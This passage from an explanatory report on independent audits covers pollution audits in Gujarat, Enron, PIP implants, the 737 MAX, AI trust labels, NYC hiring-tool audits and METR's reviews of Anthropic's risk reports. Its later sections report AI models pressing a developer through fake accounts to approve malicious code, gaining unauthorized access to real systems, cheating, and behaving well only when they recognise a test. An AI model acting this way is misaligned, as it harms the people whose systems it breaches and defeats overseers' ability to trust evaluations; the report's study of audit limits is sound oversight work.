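Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. These firms had the same training in both groups, so a lack of competence does not explain the lower figures in the control group. The groups differed in whom the auditor had to please and whether anyone would check the auditor's work.

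The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all four. Reported pollution in that group jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had a separate effect, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could take a higher fee and still misreport. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to be known as lenient even with backchecks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of doing the work.

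The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the treatment group than at control plants, mainly because of cleaner waste water. Yet the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

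The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also noted that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors. Most questions about the safety of an AI system are also harder to check twice than dust in a chimney, which has a unit of measurement and a legal limit, and which a second team can measure again a week later.

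### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The US energy company Enron reported rising profits in the late 1990s while it used partnerships, some run by its finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts every year. In late 2001 Enron restated several years of results and went bankrupt.

Enron's auditor, Andersen, had expertise and detailed accounting standards to work from, but it was not independent. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and about $27 million for other work. It had also advised on some of the partnerships whose accounting it then had to judge. In 2002 a committee of Enron's board concluded that Andersen had not met its professional responsibilities as auditor.

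Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed Enron documents as the government began to investigate, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had lost its audit business. The case shows that a checker can fail at its job even when failure could ruin it, perhaps because the people who want to keep a client this year don't expect a scandal.

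Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which placed the auditors of public companies under a new private, non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. According to Duflo and colleagues, the board decides who may perform audits, conducts investigations and sets fines. The act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, but it did not change who pays for the audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that rotation alone would not have been enough, since auditors there had to leave a plant after three years and still filed false reports.

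### PIP breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

In 2008 Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Two years later the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Schmitt had the implants removed. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that PIP had appointed to audit its quality system. TÜV was a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state designates to check whether products meet legal requirements before sale.

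Schmitt asked for €40,000 and argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud by looking at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. A German court ruled in 2013 that TÜV had not breached its duty of care, and an appeal court agreed, according to a summary by the law firm CMS (2017). Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's top court what the law required of a notified body.

*Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to visit the manufacturer without warning, examine its implants or look at its business records. However, they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply.

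This check failed because it gave the auditor too little access. The certificate covered PIP's quality system, which an auditor could approve without ever testing the silicone. A duty to act on warning signs is also weak protection against a dishonest manufacturer, who can keep those signs out of the documents the auditor sees. TÜV was not fully independent either, because PIP had chosen it. But even an auditor with no interest in the result could have missed the problem with the silicone by doing only what the directive required.

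The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that notified bodies are there to protect the patients who receive the devices. National law determines whether a patient can claim damages from a careless notified body, so the answer may differ between countries. Mezher (2017) reported in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the case had heavily influenced the revision of the EU's rules on medical devices. The new regulation requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

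### Boeing and the 737 MAX

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered new flight control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had approved the design in March 2017.

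Boeing did much of the checking behind that approval itself. US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act as the FAA's representatives. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the aircraft to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. About 45 FAA employees, 24 of them engineers, oversaw some 1,500 Boeing representatives.

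The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and it criticizes Boeing and the FAA severely. However, the task counts come from the Transportation Department's inspector general, and the staffing figures come from a panel that the FAA itself commissioned.

The representatives again lacked independence, because Boeing appointed, paid and supervised them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Earlier representatives had dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA, but under the newer system representatives went through Boeing managers. The change was meant to spare the FAA's experts from too many enquiries.

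The FAA at first kept the safety documents for MCAS to review itself, but later delegated them to Boeing and lost access to them as a result. The panel judged that FAA engineers would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls if they had known its details. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which Boeing's representatives knew of a safety problem and did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

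The standard was also a problem. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested after the crashes that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, an aircraft could meet every requirement and still have a fatal flaw, so even a fully independent check might not have been enough.

Boeing has since recovered some of its delegated powers. According to the aviation news service ch-aviation, after the crashes it lost the right to issue airworthiness certificates for its own aircraft, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA let Boeing issue some of them again from September 2025, in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026, it extended this to all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, citing eight months of data on production quality (FAA, 2026). New designs need separate approval. When the FAA approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, it said it had performed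 or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas (FAA, 2026).

### The case for checks that developers pay for

Despite these failures, there is a case for letting developers pay for checks on their own products, or even carry them out. Outsiders have to learn how a complicated product works, and the people who know it best usually work for the company that made it. This is why aviation authorities around the world, not just the FAA, delegate work to manufacturers. As aircraft became more complex, the FAA delegated more, and from 2010 to 2018 US airlines had only one passenger death. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thinks that this record led to complacency. The record is also an incomplete test of US certification, because it leaves out foreign airlines, which were flying both of the 737 MAX aircraft that crashed.

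The Boeing case partly supports using insiders. The representatives who failed to inform the FAA had tried to raise the same issues within Boeing, so they had found problems that an outsider might have missed or found later. One remedy is to let insiders do the technical work and give them a direct, protected way to report to the authority they represent. The FAA's panel recommended something like this when it called for open communication with the FAA's engineers, without fear of punishment.

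Cost is another argument, but the audits that Gujarat's plants bought for themselves cost about half as much as those in the trial partly because the auditors seem to have skipped some of the work. A better argument is that replacing an auditor wastes what the auditor has learned. Duflo and colleagues accept that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and that assigning auditors for longer than a year may be better in such cases.

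Reputation might also keep a paid checker honest, since a firm with many clients can lose more from one false report than it gains from one fee. There is some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge higher prices. But the effect was too weak to prevent widespread false reporting there, and Andersen's reputation did not protect Enron's shareholders.

A developer can pay for a check without choosing who does it. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer, pay auditors from the common fund and assign them itself. The trial in Gujarat tested a slightly different arrangement, because the researchers raised the money for the fund, but it showed that auditors behave differently when their client can't dismiss them. With the fee, the industry that creates the risk would still bear the cost, and long assignments would let auditors get to know one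 developer's systems.

A developer's own staff can do most of the work on a test that is routine and easy for a second team to repeat, as long as someone else repeats a random sample. The FAA's delegation programme was based on a similar idea. Manufacturers would handle well-understood and low-risk designs, and the FAA would stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. But the FAA also delegated MCAS, which was both new and critical to safety.

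## Do seals and regulation make people trust AI?

Most people will never read an audit report, so researchers have proposed summarizing the result in a simple label, like those on organic food. The resulting trust would be warranted, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, only if it rose when a system was good and fell when it was bad. Most experiments can't test this, because they put labels on invented products and ask people how much they would trust those products. These experiments can still show whether people respond to a label and what they think it means.

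### Experiments with labels on AI

One early study used a real label, the Digital Trust Label. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, developed it for services that pass an outside audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated both, learned about the label, and then rated both again as if each had received it.

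| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

The label helped more where the stakes were higher, but people still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one. The study's design may exaggerate the effect. All participants rated the systems first without the label and then with it, so some may have raised their ratings because they guessed the researchers expected them to.

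*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum et al., 2026) avoided this problem by comparing separate groups. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company where a fictional AI system, MyJob, decided who got an interview. In all three experiments, people who saw a label trusted the system's competence more, by 0.8 to 2.6 points on a seven-point scale. The smallest increase came from the third experiment, which is probably the best guide because its 846 participants roughly matched the UK population. The first two recruited 128 and 232 people through social media and direct messages. A label that listed the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI increased trust more than a plain one. Unlike in the Swiss survey, the stakes made no significant difference.

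Other results are less encouraging. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Trust in the issuer may help explain the larger effects elsewhere. In their third experiment, De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system, which is a good reason to believe a label if true. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) also describes a possible tipping point, beyond which a label adds nothing because people already find the system trustworthy.

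People will respond to a label even when they know little about how it was awarded. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria made-up smart fridges and voice assistants, most of them with a red, yellow or green label. Participants knew that the colour stood for how well a product met the EU's requirements, but not how it was worked out. The better the colour, the more they trusted a product and the more willing they were to use it. Pfeuffer had assigned the colours at random, so an unearned green label would presumably work just as well in a shop. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly responded more strongly to the colours, so teaching people about AI may not protect them from a misleading label.

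### What people think a label guarantees

Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label. Eleven said that its security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said so about "fair user interaction". Some said it lacked a criterion for accuracy, and one wanted to know that the AI had been right 99% of the time rather than 80%. Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

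The worry seems justified, because the label's reliability criteria include keeping the service running. A patient who saw "reliability" on a diagnostic program could easily think it meant the diagnoses were usually right. In the survey, 81% of participants preferred an AI system with a label, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

The interviewees also wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they certify. In Wischnewski and colleagues' study, people understood seals for verification least but wanted verification most. In another study, summarised by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, experts wanted certification in medicine to assess how well the doctor and the AI system perform together, which a patient could not learn from a label on the software alone.

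### Stated trust and behaviour

People can report less trust in an AI system and still be swayed by its advice almost as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings, rather than seals, on a chatbot that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with the chatbot, and some of them saw a warning that it was sycophantic. Those who saw the warning reported slightly less trust in the chatbot (by less than a fifth of a standard deviation) and were less inclined to return to it, but the warning had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. A plain notice that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect even on people's opinions of it.

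Experience with a system may affect people's trust more than its certificate does. In the 2026 experiment *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, people who believed the system was certified trusted it more before using it (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable it had been. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and this disappointment lowered their trust. But certification also made people more likely to follow an unreliable system's advice when it was correct.

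Experience can correct users' trust only if they find out about the AI's mistakes. Someone MyJob wrongly rejects will probably never know, and a patient may learn of a missed diagnosis too late.

### Whom the public wants to oversee AI

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least one in five must have used it regularly without being willing to trust it. A lack of trust does not seem to make people careful, since 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% made mistakes in their work because of AI.

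In the same survey, 70% thought that AI needs regulation, while 43% considered the current rules adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. These answers show demand for regulation, but people can want AI to be regulated and still distrust it once it is. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries and found that attitudes to AI changed suddenly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived, but have not shifted much since. AI systems have improved greatly in that time, and the EU has adopted its AI Act. Neither seems to have had much effect on general attitudes to AI, although an international average could hide changes within countries.

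People also differ in whom they trust to regulate AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, respondents tended to trust their own country most, ahead of the EU, the US and China (Combs, 2025, *AI anxiety*). About half thought the EU could manage AI responsibly, as did large majorities in Germany and the Netherlands (The Media Line, *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*). An international label might therefore need different backers in different countries.

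Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that people in Southeast Asia were the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. Good regulators may make people more comfortable with AI, or people who are confident in their institutions may be optimistic about both AI and its regulation. Americans are more sceptical of their government, but in all 50 states more people worry about too little regulation than about too much, according to dev.ua's article on the same index, *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans preferred oversight by multinational bodies and public-private partnerships, even though they rated US dominance in AI as very important.

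### The TRUSTe website seal

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman (2009) examined real websites to find out whether certified ones deserved more trust. TRUSTe was the best-known of several organisations that certified sites, often for their handling of privacy. Sites it certified, including Microsoft and eBay, could display its seal, typically on the pages where users registered or paid.

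Edelman examined about half a million of the web's most popular sites. He judged their behaviour using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered, then scanned for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
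|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. By Bayes' rule, a user who saw the seal should have lowered their estimate that a site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%. The seal remained a bad sign when Edelman compared only sites with email forms or downloads, and when he took account of the sites' popularity. This addresses the objection that certified sites may fail automated tests more often because they tend to be more complex.

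The seal could be a bad sign because sites chose whether to apply for it. Economists call this problem adverse selection, the tendency of the worst risks to seek cover or certification most eagerly. A well-known, honest shop already has customers and gains little from a seal, while a site that makes its money from spam or spyware gains more because it needs strangers to trust it.

A strict examination would have kept such sites out, but TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves. It also charged a fee of up to $7,999 a year, but only to the sites it certified. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. Users had sent it 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and it concluded that none required a site to change anything. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a test address entered there received 485 emails a week.

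Edelman suggests that users were slow to learn to ignore the seal, so later, less trustworthy sites benefited from the first members' good reputation. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. This comparison is based on the assumption that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. The seal also seems to have affected what people did. One certified company reported more registrations, and sites could measure the benefit by showing the seal to only some visitors.

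TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings when an early version of the paper appeared. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site had to make changes before it passed. But a 12% failure rate is compatible with Edelman's result if bad sites were much more likely to apply.

TRUSTe could have defended itself better by pointing out that its rules concerned privacy and did not limit how many emails a site could send. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman argues that most users would side with SiteAdvisor if it considered a site bad and TRUSTe gave that site a seal, but both assessments could be right. Maxmoolah's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it may have followed TRUSTe's rules while doing what users thought the seal ruled out.

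A rival seal, BBBOnLine Privacy, did better. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, although the numbers were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. BBBOnLine examined its applicants in detail, which led to delays and a backlog. It had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants.

### Misplaced trust and unused systems

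A careless AI label could raise trust in bad systems that carry it and lower trust in good systems that don't. De Almeida and colleagues found some evidence of the second effect. Participants who rated one labelled and one unlabelled system scored the unlabelled one about 0.3 points lower, both for competence and for their intention to use it, than participants who rated two unlabelled systems. By comparison, the label had raised the intention to use a system by about 0.6 points. The systems were imaginary, so the effect on real sales could be quite different.

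A missing label is also ambiguous, because the product may have failed the check or its maker may never have applied. Pfeuffer's participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one. That rating would be too high for a bad product and too low for a good one, such as a sound diagnostic program from a small company that can't afford an audit. Pfeuffer prefers labels with several levels, because even a low level shows that someone has assessed the product. But under a voluntary scheme, a company that expects a red label can choose not to apply. A compulsory mark such as the EU's CE mark deals with that problem, provided the check behind it is good enough.

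Misplaced trust seems the more serious risk in uses like medical diagnosis, where users may not notice errors in time. If a lax label's failures led doctors to ignore all labels, it would also soon stop getting good diagnostic programs used. Neither risk matters much for music recommendations, since listeners can judge the songs themselves. A label may also reach people who can't act on it. Job applicants, for example, can't choose which program screens them, so a label on MyJob would protect them only if employers paid attention to it.

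## How much do outside audits of AI reveal?

A label on a hiring program can only reflect what an auditor found, which depends largely on what the auditor could examine. Some auditors can only use a system as a customer would. Others can also study the model itself, its training data, the records of its use, or how the company works.

### What each kind of access can detect

Suppose a company sells a program that scores job applicants' CVs, and nobody has noticed that it marks people down for career gaps. This hurts women more than men, because more women take time off to raise children.

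An auditor who sees only the program's outputs can send it CVs and compare the scores. If women score lower on average, the auditor will probably notice. The auditor could even find the cause by testing pairs of CVs that differ only in the career gap, but would have to think of trying this. A CV has hundreds of other features that might matter, too many to test in every combination.

An auditor with access to the model's internals can measure how much each part of a CV contributes to the score, and so might find the problem without guessing. This is easier with a simple scoring formula than with a large language model, because researchers can only partly interpret a language model's billions of weights. Even a perfect understanding of the model would not show what employers do with the scores. The fault does much more damage at a firm that interviews only the top 2% of applicants than at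 one that interviews the top half.

An auditor with the training data and records could work out where the fault came from. The program may have learned from the decisions of managers who avoided applicants with career gaps. The auditor might also find that the company tested the program on the same CVs it had learned from, in which case its good test results mean little. But auditors can see only what the company recorded and kept, and last year's records are poor evidence about a version released last week.

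Finally, the auditor can examine the company's procedures by reading internal documents and interviewing staff. This can show whether anyone retests the program after an update, and whether an employee who finds a problem can delay a release. It is good evidence of how likely the company is to catch its mistakes. But an auditor could approve excellent procedures without noticing that the current program marks down mothers, much as TÜV approved PIP's quality system without testing the silicone.

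An early proposal, *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021), combined several of these. Developers would assess the risks of a highly automated system before deploying it. The system would then keep an audit trail, a running record of its operation that investigators could use to reconstruct a failure. Auditors would also check that the system met legal requirements in each place it operated. For the hiring program, an audit trail could show which version rejected which applicants. It would reveal the unequal treatment of women only if someone had also recorded the applicants' sex, which many employers would rather not do.

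### New York City's audits of hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under its Local Law 144, an independent auditor must examine each tool every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses one.

The central measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a program recommends 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The auditor needs only the program's results and the applicants' sex, race and ethnicity to calculate the ratio. It would probably reveal the bias against mothers, though not its cause. It would miss a program that rejected everyone over 50, because the law does not cover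 age. The law also does not require employers to stop using a tool that does badly.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices that applicants should be able to find. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, though these figures look bad. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, since it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision and employers judge that for themselves. When an employer publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it has complied, which is the problem the study's title refers to. The study also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring software may be that fair, but an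 employer with a bad result could also decide that the law didn't cover its tool, and readers would then see only the good results.

The New York State Comptroller later examined how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that the Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the inaccurate reviews and the handling of complaints. The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, added that the department found breaches especially hard to spot when employers disclosed nothing. Applicants often didn't know that software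 had screened them, so they had little reason to complain. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The 18 published bias audits may all be accurate, but the law let employers decide whether anyone would see an audit, and the city rarely checked their decisions.

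### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Auditors of the most capable general-purpose models look for other dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* (2026) arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Anthropic considered it unlikely that its models were hiding strong abilities. It expected little harm from the misalignment it knew about, and thought it very unlikely that severe misalignment across many situations had gone unnoticed. It also thought that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop a model that tried to do something catastrophic.

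METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. In October, three of its staff assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but changed none of its conclusions.

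Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained them. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reason for their agreement matters because it will stop applying as models become more capable. Good alignment might carry over to a more capable model trained in the same way, but if a model is harmless because it is too weak, every improvement in its abilities removes some of the reassurance. Anthropic listed among its report's limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believed, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

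The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

METR's reviewers were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, which weakens their agreement as evidence. As with the lenient checker, their criticisms are more informative than their approval.

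METR (2026) reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR, which had seen non-public material, noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of newer evidence, including METR's own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

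### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. METR's misalignment review appeared five days later, but METR had agreed to it under the older, narrower terms.

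The new arrangement produced its first results in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but after seeing a private version of the report and extensive other data, it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviewers who saw only the public report would have had much less evidence for that concern.

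Readers could not check most of the reasoning, though. METR published its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn different conclusions from it.

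A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had warned against relying on private judgements of this sort. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that the science is too young for settled standards. She concludes that outside investigators should gather new evidence and publish as much as they can. Other companies could then copy the methods that work, and independent scientists could form their own views. People could also better judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

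Anthropic replies that some of this information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that a company can be accountable without publishing it by giving evaluators deep access. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. They disagree about how much, and a company under competitive pressure has a reason to redact too much. METR's assessment includes a useful compromise, a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still don't know what the missing evidence was, but they know roughly how much of the argument they are taking on trust.

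### The limits of testing

Even an auditor with complete access and no redactions has to draw conclusions from a limited number of tests. Those tests can reveal failures, but a system that passes all of them could still fail in a situation they didn't cover.

An auditor can use a clean test record to estimate an upper limit on a system's failure rate. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of its uses, the chance that it gets through *n* randomly chosen tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a limit of roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 1,000 successful tests, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But if employers run a million CVs through the system, a 0.3% failure rate would produce 3,000 mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and it doesn't account for a person who deliberately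 looks for the one input that makes the system misbehave.

Serious failures can be very rare. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to other people's real systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. An auditor who examined a random 1,000 of them would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the incidents.

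*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting material to share with METR. The outside check helped before METR had looked at anything, because preparing for it made the company go through its records again. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out, so this search depended partly on an Anthropic model's judgement of Anthropic models.

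Tests can also fail to show the limits of what a model can do. In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, mainly by sending requests to the model from outside. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did not have hard enough tasks ready. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be confident.

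By 1 September METR had assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1. This time METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had ten working days for a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary, which METR then approved.

Another difficulty is that models change faster than auditors can report on them, as these dates show. METR's misalignment review of 20 October covered the risk as it stood in July, and Anthropic released a new model in between. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in New York, where a hiring tool can go through several updates between its yearly audits.

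### Models that recognise a test

Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. In an interview for Lawfare, Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, discusses the similar difficulty of making AI safety tests proof against deception, which he calls the "Volkswagen problem" (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). An AI company could cheat as Volkswagen did, by training a model to do well on the tests the company expects. A model might also behave better in tests without anyone at the company intending it, because it detects signs that the situation is artificial.

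A model that recognises a test and behaves well in it will pass, whatever it does elsewhere. METR (2026) raised this concern in March about Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its work. More tests of the same kind do not solve this, because the model may recognise those too.

While the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or could tell that they were being evaluated. Either would lead to good behaviour in the tests, so the results can't show which is right.

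A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real environment for a simulation. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Bad behaviour in a simulation is therefore not necessarily harmless, since the model may not know whether it is in one.

Auditors have some ways to examine more than a model's behaviour. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the reasoning the model wrote before answering. This helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also exposed many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything in the model's development might make the results misleading. Both methods need the company's cooperation.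 Reviewing the reasoning works only as long as models write down what influences them, and the checklist works only if the company knows the answers and gives them truthfully.

### Auditing the company over time

If a test of one model goes out of date within weeks, it may be better to examine the company that keeps producing new ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk, over a period of one month, from AI agents that the four companies used internally. These agents can include unreleased models, which a check at release would come too late to cover. METR (2026) later judged regular assessments of this kind much more promising than examining each model at release.

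With continuous monitoring, an auditor could see a system's logs at any time and might discover a harmful change within days instead of at the next review. It would also be harder for a model or a company to behave well only during scheduled reviews. But monitoring produces far more material than people can read, so another AI system has to read most of it. Anthropic's incomplete search and METR's doubts about the company's monitoring both suggest that this kind of AI review is still unreliable.

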